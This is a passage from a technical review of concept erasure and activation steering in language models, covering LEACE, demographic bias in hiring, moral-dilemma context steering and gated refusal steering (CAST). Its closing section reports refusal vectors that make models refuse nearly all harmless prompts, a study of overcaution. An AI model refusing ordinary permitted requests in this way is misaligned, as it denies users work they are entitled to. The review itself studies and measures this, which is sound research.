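Removing one direction can leave part of a variable behind. *LEACE* (2023) shows that removal is complete for linear classifiers, meaning that none can predict the group better than a constant guess, if and only if the groups have the same average activation. This holds for every convex loss function, including the usual measures of prediction error.

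LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the groups' average activations, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards one group, and the edit subtracts that multiple of δ. Multiplying the fraction by 1 − k would turn removal into rescaling, leaving k times the original difference between the averages.

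The whitened edit by Karvonen and Marks lacks this guarantee. Suppose the activation has two entries, the groups' averages differ by (3, 1), and the entries' standard deviations are 3 and 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives the direction (1, 1). Setting the projection onto this direction to a constant removes (2, 2) from the difference and leaves (1, −1), which a linear classifier could still use. LEACE also adjusts for the standard deviations when it measures the activation, but it subtracts along (3, 1), so no difference between the averages remains.

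Complete linear erasure can still leave a model biased. *LEACE* reports a test on short biographies using BERT, an older language model. After erasure, a gender classifier performed at chance on BERT's activations. A second classifier predicted each person's profession. The typical difference between the shares of men and women whose profession it recognised correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting this classifier to the edited activations raised the difference to 0.158.

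This can happen because equal averages over everyone do not imply equal averages within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions conflict whenever the variable and the task are associated. Global erasure must then either destroy the linear information about the task or leave the variable readable among cases with the same task label.

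In hiring, for example, suppose that 80% of the women but only 20% of the men in the data used for the erasure have long experience, and that long experience still adds 1 to a linear score afterwards. Experience then adds 0.8 to the women's average and 0.2 to the men's. The erasure guarantees equal averages, so a man must score 0.6 more than an equally experienced woman. The erasure has created this bias, and counterfactual pairs would detect it.

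An experimenter can avoid the problem by finding the direction from counterfactual pairs, or from synthetic data in which gender is unrelated to qualifications. He and colleagues instead propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task group. They tested it on image models rather than language models. With chest X-rays, ordinary LEACE left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE and left a similar amount of leakage.

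The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the erasure, so the groups' averages may still differ on new prompts. And it applies only to linear predictors. If men's projections are 4 or 6 and women's are 2 or 8, both groups average 5, but their distance from 5 separates them perfectly. A transformer's later layers can compute this distance, so they may still be able to use gender after an edit in a middle layer.

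Nonlinear erasure methods try to remove such patterns too, usually with greater side effects. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), removing a few dimensions can make a concept much harder to recover, but strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace, which may make the activations less useful. *MANCE* (2026) therefore tests each eraser on both the concept to remove, such as gender, and a concept that should survive, such as profession.

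An edit at one layer changes the activations in all later ones, so *LEACE* erases a variable at every layer by fitting the edits in order, each on the output of the layers already edited. Removing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random subspaces had no effect. A cruder method, also meant to remove only parts of speech, raised it to 3.24. A drop in performance after an edit is therefore poor evidence of how much the model relied on the variable, unless the edit removed little else.

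Matching the averages is simpler if each prompt's group is known. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that if an edit may change only one group's activations, the smallest change that matches the averages is to add the difference between them to each of that group's activations. This constant vector closes the gap because only one group receives it. In the first example, moving women's projection from 7 to 3 would remove the gap of 0.4 and lower the average log odds by 0.2. But the program would have to know or infer every applicant's gender.

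### A race subspace that transferred poorly

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) searches for a subspace instead of a single direction. Nguyen and Tan gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented university and job applications in which only the name indicated race. They then trained a subspace so that copying its contents from one applicant to another had the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. In Gemma, the best subspace for admissions covered 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last token of one layer, and it achieved this in 85% of cases.

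Nguyen and Tan tried two ways of removing race. Averaging replaces the contents of the subspace with their mean over all races, as affine concept editing does for one direction. Projection sets them to zero. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the decision across Asian, Black, Latino and White names for the same qualifications, averaged over applications. The score runs from 0 to 50. The table shows the results for Gemma, with changes in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

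| Test | Bias before | Averaging: bias | Averaging: acceptance | Projection: bias | Projection: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.00 | 2.60 | +7.56 |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.31 | 0.00 | −64.38 |
| Hiring, with admissions subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 | 12.22 | −55.56 |
| Admissions as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 | 0.00 | −40.94 |
| Admissions with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 | 28.91 | −1.62 |

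The scores of 0.00 come from a model that rejects everyone. In hiring, this happened when projection set the subspace to zero, whereas averaging reduced the bias and barely changed the output level. The model still worked after projection in only one of the two decision tasks, admissions. Choosing zero instead of a neutral value can therefore stop the model from working.

The admissions subspace transferred to hiring, but not to a different layout of the same admissions question. When the prompt used a bulleted list, the bias score fell mainly because the edited model accepted no more than about 5% of any group. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging reduced the bias, but replacing the whole activation with an average did almost as well. The transfer to hiring is less impressive than it looks, because removing a random subspace of the same size lowered the score from 7.28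 to 3.95. In Llama, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32% but failed in hiring, and the subspace did not transfer to the other settings.

Karvonen and Marks chose synthetic data for their directions partly to test whether they could avoid this failure. Their directions may have transferred better because they used larger models, edited every layer and token, or removed one direction per variable instead of a quarter of the dimensions. A large subspace trained on decisions in one layout can capture more features of that layout. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so anyone who finds a direction on one kind of prompt needs to repeat the counterfactual test on the prompts the system will receive.

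Instructions also worked less well than the edit in Nguyen and Tan's experiments. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34 and lowered the acceptance rate by 20 points.

### Demographic sensitivity in 2026

Sensitivity to race and gender remains common. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. The instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. These differences are relative, so a model that selected 40% of men would select about 45% of women.

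To find out where the effects came from, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained versions. The further training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. It also increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Much of the change may therefore be a general increase in the models' sensitivity, like setting k above 1 for nearly every variable at once. Relative to the weights on qualifications, those on gender and race grew by roughly 10% to 50%, while the weight on disability shrank.

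Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found a comparable change in two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily). Training on example answers substantially altered the part of the activations associated with each behaviour. Training with rewards largely preserved that part, but changed how often the model entered the states associated with the behaviour or how strongly those states influenced the output. If training changes the influence of gender in the same way, a k between 0 and 1 would be a natural correction, but the study did not cover facts in the prompt, such as gender.

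Which gender a model favors also depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models for salary estimates on 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A constant bonus for men would reduce the interview gaps that Karvonen and Marks found but widen these salary gaps. Removing the gender direction could in principle reduce both.

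Editing the gender direction might not remove all of the salary gap, however. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated these descriptions from the names, titles and pronouns. Wherever the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A model may represent "decisive" as a qualification along a separate direction, in which case editing the gender direction would leave the word's effect on salary in place. Employers may have reason to keep that effect, since the word may describe something relevant to the job.

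### Weakening or amplifying a variable

Setting k to 0 suits race and gender in hiring. A triage model that underweights severity would need k above 1, and a simulated survey respondent whose opinions depend too much on party would need k between 0 and 1. Few published tests use such values, and the closest ones either depart from the rescaling formula or involve different kinds of decisions from those discussed here.

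*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) varied the strength of steering against dialect bias from 0 to 1. As the strength rose, each model's predictions for African American English and standard English agreed more often. On the main measure of agreement, Phi-4 rose steadily from 0.74 to 0.87 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.51 to 0.63. Full strength was not always best, since Phi-4's perplexity on standard English worsened from 26.5 to 45.2. These results suggest that partial steering can partly reduce sensitivity, and that the best strength depends on how much damage is acceptable.

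*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) instead amplified the output of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The aim was for models to consider people's identities in questions about culture but treat everyone equally in neutral ones. At a factor of five, answers to cultural questions were still improving, but the models also began to treat people differently in neutral questions. In Llama, the loss on neutral questions exceeded the gain on cultural ones even with smaller factors. A fixed factor above 1 applies to every prompt, so it can raise b where b should be zero.

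*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied negative scaling to the part of BERT's activations that represented whether a word was inside a relative clause. Reflecting this part to the opposite side, as k = −1 does, made BERT choose the wrong verb form more often in sentences where the clause separated subject and verb. Stronger reflections had similar effects, but at six to eight times the normal size they also began to cause errors in control sentences, probably because they moved the activations too far from any that the model normally produces.

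To reach an intermediate value of b, an experimenter can measure b with counterfactual pairs at several values of k, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and plot the results. If the later layers respond linearly, the points fall on a straight line. In the example with two directions, the line is b = 0.2 + 0.4k. The value at k = 0 is the sensitivity that other directions carry, and the slope is the part this edit can control.

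Amplification also requires that the answer already depend on the direction. If the readout weight along u is zero, multiplying the projection by any k leaves the log odds unchanged. The readout weight may be zero for the severity information that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found in their models' activations.

Even when amplification works, it multiplies the errors along u together with the signal. Suppose severe and mild cases differ by 0.4 in log odds because of u. Among equally severe cases, the log odds vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 because of u and 0.4 for other reasons. At k = 1, d′ is about 0.9. At k = 2 it is 1.4, but no value of k can raise it above 2, because at large k almost all the error comes from u. Doubling k doubles b in this example, so the increase in b would overstate how much better the model had become at telling the cases apart.

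## Steering with an interaction term

Rescaling can only strengthen or weaken a link that already exists between a variable's direction and the answer. Interaction-term steering can also create a link, because the strength of the push depends on the variable:

h′ = h + α·x·v

The edit now includes the product αx, which measured changes in sensitivity in the regression. With a linear readout, the log odds become w · h + αx(w · v), so each unit of α changes the gap between two groups by w · v. The vector v can be any direction that affects the answer, even one unrelated to the variable.

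Suppose men's log odds of an interview are −0.4 and women's are +0.4, a gap of 0.8, and w · v is 0.5. The result of steering depends on whether the experimenter codes men and women as −½ and +½ or as 0 and 1.

| α | Coding of x | Men | Women | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | ±½ | −0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.25 |
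| −1.6 | ±½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.6 | 0 or 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| −3.2 | ±½ | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0 |
| −3.2 | 0 or 1 | −0.40 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Both codings change the gap equally, because x differs by 1 between the groups in each. With ±½, each group's interview rate moves half the distance, in opposite directions, and the average doesn't change. With 0 and 1, only the women's rate moves, which changes the average too. At α = −1.6, the first coding gives everyone an interview rate of 50%, and the second gives everyone 40%.

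If the groups differ in size, an employer who wants to keep the average over all applicants constant has to subtract the mean of x instead. *LEACE* derives an edit of this kind for cases where the label of every input is known. For two groups it reduces to

h′ = h − (z − z̄)δ

where z is 0 or 1, z̄ is its mean, and δ is the difference between the groups' average activations. This is interaction-term steering with v = δ and α = −1, and it is the smallest edit that removes all correlation between the activations and the label. If 80% of the applicants in the example are men, it raises men's log odds by 0.16 and lowers women's by 0.64. Both end at −0.24, which was the average over all applicants before the edit.

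Rescaling uses the variable as it is represented in the activation, but with an interaction term, a person, a program or a probe has to supply x for every input. The change in the gap is therefore weak evidence about the model. If x recorded whether an application's number was odd or even, the same edit would make the model favour even-numbered applications. Adding αx(w · v) directly to the score for "yes" would have the same effect on the answer.

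### The difference-of-differences vector

An experimenter might hope to avoid supplying x by finding a vector for the sensitivity itself. The natural candidate uses a second variable, z, that changes how much the model responds to x:

d = [h(x=1, z=1) − h(x=0, z=1)] − [h(x=1, z=0) − h(x=0, z=0)]

Each h is an average activation over prompts. In triage, x could be 1 for severe cases and 0 for mild ones, and z could be 1 if the prompt contains an instruction to give severity more weight. The subtractions in d cancel whatever severity adds regardless of the instruction and whatever the instruction adds regardless of severity, leaving only the part that depends on the combination. If the activations were a simple sum of a severity part and an instruction part, d would be zero.

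With a linear readout, w · d is the difference between the two sensitivities. Suppose b for severity is 2.0 with the instruction and 1.2 without it, so w · d is 0.8. Adding d to every prompt that lacks the instruction is still constant steering, so it raises the log odds by 0.8 for severe and mild cases alike and leaves b at 1.2. Raising b to 2.0 would require adding x·d, where x is ½ for severe cases and −½ for mild ones, so the experimenter would again need to know x. The advantage of d over an arbitrary v is that it makes the whole difference between severe and mild activations match the one that the instruction produces, which could matter if later layers use more of that difference than a single readout does.

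Research on how models represent truth already uses such vectors. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote facts in four forms, true or false and affirmed or negated. Subtracting the truth direction for negated statements from the one for affirmed statements gives what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction. The interaction was strong in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction fitted to affirmed statements ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time for new affirmed statements but only 8% of the time for negated ones.

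What this vector captures depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. For example, four sentences might say that Paris is or is not in France or Japan. If x is truth and z is affirmation, the vector equals both sentences about France minus both sentences about Japan, so it is a direction for naming the correct country. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds a direction of this kind in Llama 2, separate from those for truth and negation. If x is instead whether the sentence names the correct country, the same formula gives the true sentences minus the false ones, which is a general truth direction. Under a linear readout, adding that direction to every prompt would make the model more likely to call any statement true, without making it better at telling true from false.

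The vector also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. Because d combines four averages, sampling noise will keep it from being exactly zero even if there is no interaction. An experimenter can compare its length with that of vectors computed from shuffled labels.

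*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) uses a similar contrast between model versions and prompt types to isolate what safety training changed. These studies use the vectors to read or compare activations. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have used a difference-of-differences vector to steer sensitivity, with or without x.

### Contextual MoralChoice

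The most direct attempt to steer a sensitivity comes from Sauter and Schirmer, whose moral dilemmas appeared earlier as a case where the right value of b is open to dispute. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers then reviewed:

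- **Outcome (269 dilemmas):** killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotional (138):** the hostages' terrified screams are audible on a recording.
- **Relational (178):** the hostages are "your family".

Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, with three wordings of the question, both orders of the two actions and ten repetitions of each combination. Sensitivity is the rate of rule-breaking in the varied version minus the rate in the plain one. Average sensitivity across the models was largest for outcomes and smallest for relationships.

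The finding that stricter models were no less sensitive comes from regressing each model's rate in the varied versions on its rate in the plain ones. A slope of 1 means the shift is the same number of points at any baseline. The slopes were 1.07, 0.87 and 0.89, and all three 95% intervals included 1, but the intervals are wide (the emotional one runs from 0.72 to 1.02). The conclusion also depends on the scale. A rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81 in log odds, while a rise from 45% to 55% is 0.40, so if the shift in points is constant, stricter models are more sensitive in log odds.

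Of all the variations, replacing strangers with family had the largest effect on people and the smallest on the models. In the human survey, it raised rule-breaking by 12.2 points, suffering by 10.5 and outcomes by 8.3. Comparing individual dilemmas is much less informative. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation between a model's shifts and people's has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 correlations do.

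Sauter and Schirmer did not include variations with morally irrelevant details. The outcome and emotional versions are about 10 to 12 words longer than the plain ones, so some of their shift could be a reaction to added text of any kind. Length cannot explain the shift in the relational versions, which are only one or two words longer.

### Steering the response to context

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each dilemma, they subtracted the plain prompt's last-token activation from the varied prompt's. They then averaged these differences into one vector, s, for each type of variation. They weighted each dilemma by how much the variation raised the probability of rule-breaking, and gave no weight to dilemmas where the probability did not rise.

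They added αs at every token of one layer, with α from −5 to 5, and then restored each activation to its original length. They computed each vector from 106 dilemmas and tested it on 32 others. The table is based on straight lines fitted to the results, and all gaps are in percentage points.

| Variation | Gap at α = 0 | Change per unit of α | α where the gap is zero | Gap at α = −5 | Gap at α = 5 |
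|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 8.9 | 2.2 | −4.0 | −2.1 | 19.9 |
| Emotional | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.9 | −10.6 | 15.4 |
| Relational | 5.8 | 1.7 | −3.4 | −2.7 | 14.3 |

The 95% intervals for all three slopes exclude zero. Steering at α = 5 raised the gap more than a system prompt that told the model to give the context more weight. For muting, the system prompt produced a lower gap than α = −5 only for outcomes. A lower gap is not necessarily better muting, because the target is zero and steering had already pushed the gap below that.

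Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 points. Some individual scores fell further. At α = −5, the emotional vector lowered accuracy on commonsense moral judgements from 70.8% to 58.6%. The ethics average understates the damage because two of its five components stayed at about 50% at every strength, which suggests that the model was giving the same answer to nearly every question in them. Without those two, the outcome vector at −5 lowered the average by 6.6 points instead of 4.0.

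Sauter and Schirmer conclude that steering can reliably increase or decrease contextual sensitivity. But they added the vector only to the varied prompts and compared the answers with those to unsteered plain prompts. In effect, they used interaction-term steering with x as 0 or 1, and they supplied x themselves. With a linear readout, the gap is

w · (h_varied + αs) − w · h_plain = b + α(w · s)

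so it has to move if the vector affects the answer at all. A vector for a general willingness to break rules would pass the same test. The weighting makes it likely that s contains such a component, since it favours the dilemmas in which the answer changed most.

The equation also explains why strongly negative steering strengths reverse the effect. Removing a variable's direction stops once the two versions match, but subtracting a vector can go past that point. For the emotional variation, a strength of about −0.9 cancels the average effect. At −5, a description of suffering makes rule-breaking 10.6 points less likely, which is more than four times the size of the original effect and in the opposite direction. Even at −0.9, positive and negative gaps would remain in individual dilemmas, because the subtraction is the same whether the suffering had changed the answer greatly or not at all.

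Cancelling the outcome effect took a strength of −4, four times the weighted average difference between varied and plain activations. If s contained everything the variation changed, and the later layers responded linearly, a strength of about −1 should have been enough. Some of the effect probably reaches the answer by other routes, but restoring the activations to their original length also weakens the steering.

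### Steering both versions

Testing whether s controls sensitivity requires adding it to the plain and varied prompts at the same strength. Sauter and Schirmer did not report this comparison, but they also added the vectors to the plain prompts alone to see whether steering could imitate the context. Subtracting one set of slopes from the other gives the expected change in the gap when both versions receive the vector. All values are percentage points per unit of α.

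| Variation | Varied prompts steered | Plain prompts steered | Both steered (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Emotional | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Relational | 1.7 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

The vectors moved the plain prompts at least as much as the varied ones. With both versions steered, a strength of −5 would widen the gap by only 1 to 1.5 points instead of closing it. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. On this evidence, s mainly changes the output level, as the derivation for constant steering predicts, and the reported control over sensitivity came from choosing which prompts to steer.

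Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered both versions. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour in the same setting can be taboo, normal or expected, depending on a detail of the context. They subtracted average activations in one kind of context from those in another, much as Sauter and Schirmer did, and added the resulting vector to both members of 1,532 matched pairs. Then they measured the gap between the model's scores for the two contexts and how often it ranked them correctly. The table averages results across four models and subtracts the effect of random vectors.

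| Answer format | Change in separation | Change in correct rankings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | −0.86 | −1.48 |
| Two letters swapped | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Label words | +0.10 | −0.57 |
| Code words | −0.08 | −0.17 |

Steering did not reliably help the models distinguish the contexts. In the original format, the same kind of vector raised the target label's score relative to the alternative by 4.63, so the change in level was more than five times the change in separation. The scores are log probabilities averaged over the tokens of each answer, so they can be compared only within a format.

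Gao and colleagues also found that many of these vectors followed the answer letters instead of the answers' meaning. When "expected" moved from option C to another letter, a vector built to favour "expected" still pushed the model towards C. Vectors from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, lost 98% of this effect. The effect varied by model and task. Averaging vectors over all six assignments of letters to labels reduced the effect in every model but still didn't improve the rankings.

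This matters for Sauter and Schirmer's experiment because they also took their vectors from the last token of prompts with lettered options. In nearly all their dilemmas, the second action in the source data is the one that breaks the rule, so vectors extracted with the actions only in that order could carry a preference for B. But they evaluated the model with both orders, which would largely cancel the effect of such a preference, so the letters are unlikely to explain the shifts in rule-breaking.

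If an experimenter supplies x on purpose, the relevant baseline for the context vector is a response vector of matched effect, or a constant added to the answer's score, under the same values of x. The context vector is useful only if it does better than these, for example by adjusting the answer to each dilemma according to how much the context had changed it. Ma's gender experiment instead applied the same push to every dictator, so it could not move the gap automatically in this way.

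### Evidence on stakes

The outcome variation is the closest Contextual MoralChoice comes to testing how stakes affect decisions. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the core outcomes fixed and change only the emphasis, so the variation mostly makes the stakes more prominent rather than larger. The added clause can still suggest higher stakes, as when killing the gang's leader also prevents further crimes.

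Other researchers have varied the stakes without steering the model. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the blinds, which are compulsory bets, in a game between models. It reports that the models' risk-taking changed as the blinds rose, and that the slope of this response, which is a sensitivity to stakes, differed between models. However, higher blinds also raise the cost of playing, so they change the rewards of each choice as well as its importance.

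Attaching consequences to a fixed gamble separates the two better. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount in tokens, then adds a short explanation of what the tokens are worth. Depending on the version, more tokens bring extra computing cores, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person at $10 per token. The gamble and the sure amount stay the same, so the versions with and without the explanation form a counterfactual pair. The explanation changes the kind of reward as well as its importance, so varying the exchange rate would isolate the effect of the stakes better.

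Larger stakes can also make choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scores how closely a model's choices fit some stable set of preferences, where 1 is perfect. Qwen's score for choices about risk was 0.932 when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10, 0.899 at 100 and 0.802 at 1,000. A model that becomes more erratic will seem to respond less to everything else in the prompt. Experimenters who change sensitivity to stakes should therefore check b for another variable at each level of stakes.

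Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, steered Qwen2.5-7B along a direction for stakes, which they computed by subtracting its average activation on 50 low-stakes prompts from its average activation on 50 high-stakes prompts. They report that adding this vector while the model answered low-stakes prompts made its answers more cautious, and that subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made them more confident.

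This is interaction-term steering with centred coding and a negative α, since the two groups move in opposite directions. Because the vector is the full difference between the groups' averages, a strength of 0.5 moves both averages to the midpoint and a strength of 1 swaps them. Cahyono and Subramanian tested strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They supplied x themselves, so even a clear narrowing of the gap would not show that the vector controls how much the model considers stakes.

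The evidence for any effect is also thin, consisting of a few example answers without rates. In one, the steered model was asked whether to take a walk or stretch, and it gave advice about buying a laptop. In another, it answered "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances". These look more like damaged answers than calibrated caution.

A better experiment would vary only the amount at stake in one gamble, for example using $1, $10, $100 and $1,000. For interaction-term steering, x could be the base-10 logarithm of the amount minus the mean logarithm, which gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With w · v = 0.5 and α = −1, the slope (the change in log odds per tenfold increase in the amount) would fall by 0.5, while the average log odds over the four amounts would stay the same. The experimenter could then add the high-minus-low-stakes vector at the same strength to all four versions.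 If the slope changed here too, the vector would be altering the model's own response to stakes, because the edit would contain no information about the amount.

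## Using a probe to decide when and how much to steer

Interaction-term steering needs a value of x for every input, but a deployed model receives only a prompt. A probe can estimate x from the activations, and a gate can turn the estimate into a steering strength. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give the general form:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·v

Most gates start from a score s = c · h + c₀, where c holds the probe's weights and c₀ is a constant. They differ in what they do with the score:

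- A threshold gate is 1 if s is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise.
- A probability gate is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which lies between 0 and 1.
- A linear gate is s itself, which can also be negative.

Suppose severity x ranges from −2 to 2 and the probe measures it perfectly, so s = x. Without steering, the log odds of sending a patient to the emergency department are 0.4x. A full push adds α(w · v) = 0.5 to the log odds.

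| Severity | Unsteered | Threshold gate (cut-off 0) | Probability gate | Linear gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.74 | −1.80 |
| −1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.80 |

The linear gate changes the slope directly, from 0.4 to 0.9. The threshold gate adds a step of 0.5 at the cut-off and leaves the slope at 0.4 on either side, so the model separates a patient at 2 from one at 1 no better than before. The probability gate makes the step gradual. The threshold and probability gates also raise the output level, here by 0.25 on average, unless the experimenter subtracts the gate's average value. For a variable with only two values, such as whether a request is harmful, a step is enough.

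A linear gate also changes the model's sensitivity to every other variable that affects the probe's score. If two activations differ by δ, the gate changes the gap between their log odds by α(c · δ)(w · v), regardless of what caused the difference. Rescaling is the special case in which c and v both lie along the target variable's direction.

### The cost of gate errors

Suppose a threshold gate fires on a share t of the cases that have the variable and on a share f of those that don't. With a linear readout, each firing adds α(w · v) to the log odds. The average rises by t·α(w · v) in the first group and f·α(w · v) in the second, so

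change in the gap = (t − f)·α(w · v)

change in the untargeted cases = f·α(w · v)

With t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a push of 1, the gap grows by 0.8, and the cases the experimenter meant to leave alone move by 0.1. Growing the gap by 1 takes a push of 1.25, which moves those cases by 0.125. A stronger push multiplies both effects, so it can't improve the ratio between them.

The errors behind these averages are spread unevenly across cases. With a push of 3, the gate misfires on one in ten untargeted cases and moves those by the full 3, while the rest don't move. If the probability of a yes was 5% for each untargeted case before steering, it rises to 51% where the gate misfires, and the average over all untargeted cases rises to 9.6%.

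Mistakes make up a larger share of steered prompts when the variable is rare. If only 1% of prompts have the variable, the same gate fires correctly on 0.9% of all prompts and wrongly on 9.9%, so 11 of every 12 steered prompts are mistakes. A gate's errors can also make the model sensitive to another variable. If a gate for harmful requests fires on 5% of harmless prompts in standard English and 25% of those in African American English, steering adds a gap of 0.2·α(w · v) between the dialects.

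A gate that fires at random has t = f, so it changes the level but not the gap, which makes it a good control. *VERS* (2026) reports a probe that did no better than random pauses. The experiment steered a reasoning model to use fewer tokens and used the probe to decide when to pause the steering. The probe's pauses preserved twice as many productive episodes of doubt as random pauses of about the same total length, but most of the doubt they let through was redundant. Accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with random pauses, and the probe saved 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for random pauses.

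Estimating t and f also requires testing both kinds of input. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered a vision-language model towards abstaining when an image and question do not support an answer. A model that always abstained would look perfect on unanswerable questions, so they also scored answerable ones, partly with a benchmark that pairs solvable and unsolvable versions. Their gate steers more strongly when features associated with abstaining are already active. It helped most when the question did not fit the image or the answer options. When the right answer was missing from the options, rejecting high-uncertainty answers remained competitive. A gate can evidently work for one kind of target and miss another, so an experimenter should estimate t separately for each kind.

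### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a threshold gate to fix a problem with refusal vectors, which make a model refuse almost everything. Their method, CAST, has four steps:

1. Find a refusal vector from ordinary instructions followed by refusing or complying openings. The vector is the direction along which the centred activations vary most.
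2. Find a condition vector in the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones.
3. Search for the layer, cut-off and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separate the two sets.
4. Check the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets it, add the refusal vector throughout the answer.

The check uses the cosine between the activation and its projection onto the condition vector. This equals the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and the condition vector, so it discards the sign. The search in the third step therefore has to determine whether high or low values indicate harm. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the value at layer 7 is below 0.048.

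Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates for four of them.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: constant | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: constant | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
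| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

These rates give a rough estimate of t and f. If the gate is equally likely to fire whether or not steering would change the answer, t is the share of the constant vector's effect on harmful prompts that remains when the gate is used. For Hermes 2 Pro, this is (83.3 − 19.3)/(98.0 − 19.3), or 0.81. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives f = 0.02. Across six of the models, t is between 0.76 and 0.83 and f is at most 0.07. The estimate fails for the larger Qwen model, which refused more harmful prompts with the gate than with constant steering.

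In Hermes 2 Pro, the log-odds gap in refusal between harmful and harmless prompts was 3.2 without steering, 1.5 with constant steering and 5.3 with the gate. So the gate made refusal more sensitive to harm, while constant steering mostly raised the overall level of refusal. In Zephyr, the gate widened the gap in percentage points but shrank it in log odds, from 5.6 without steering to 4.6. The 5.6 figure is very imprecise because it depends on a single refusal among 500 harmless prompts.

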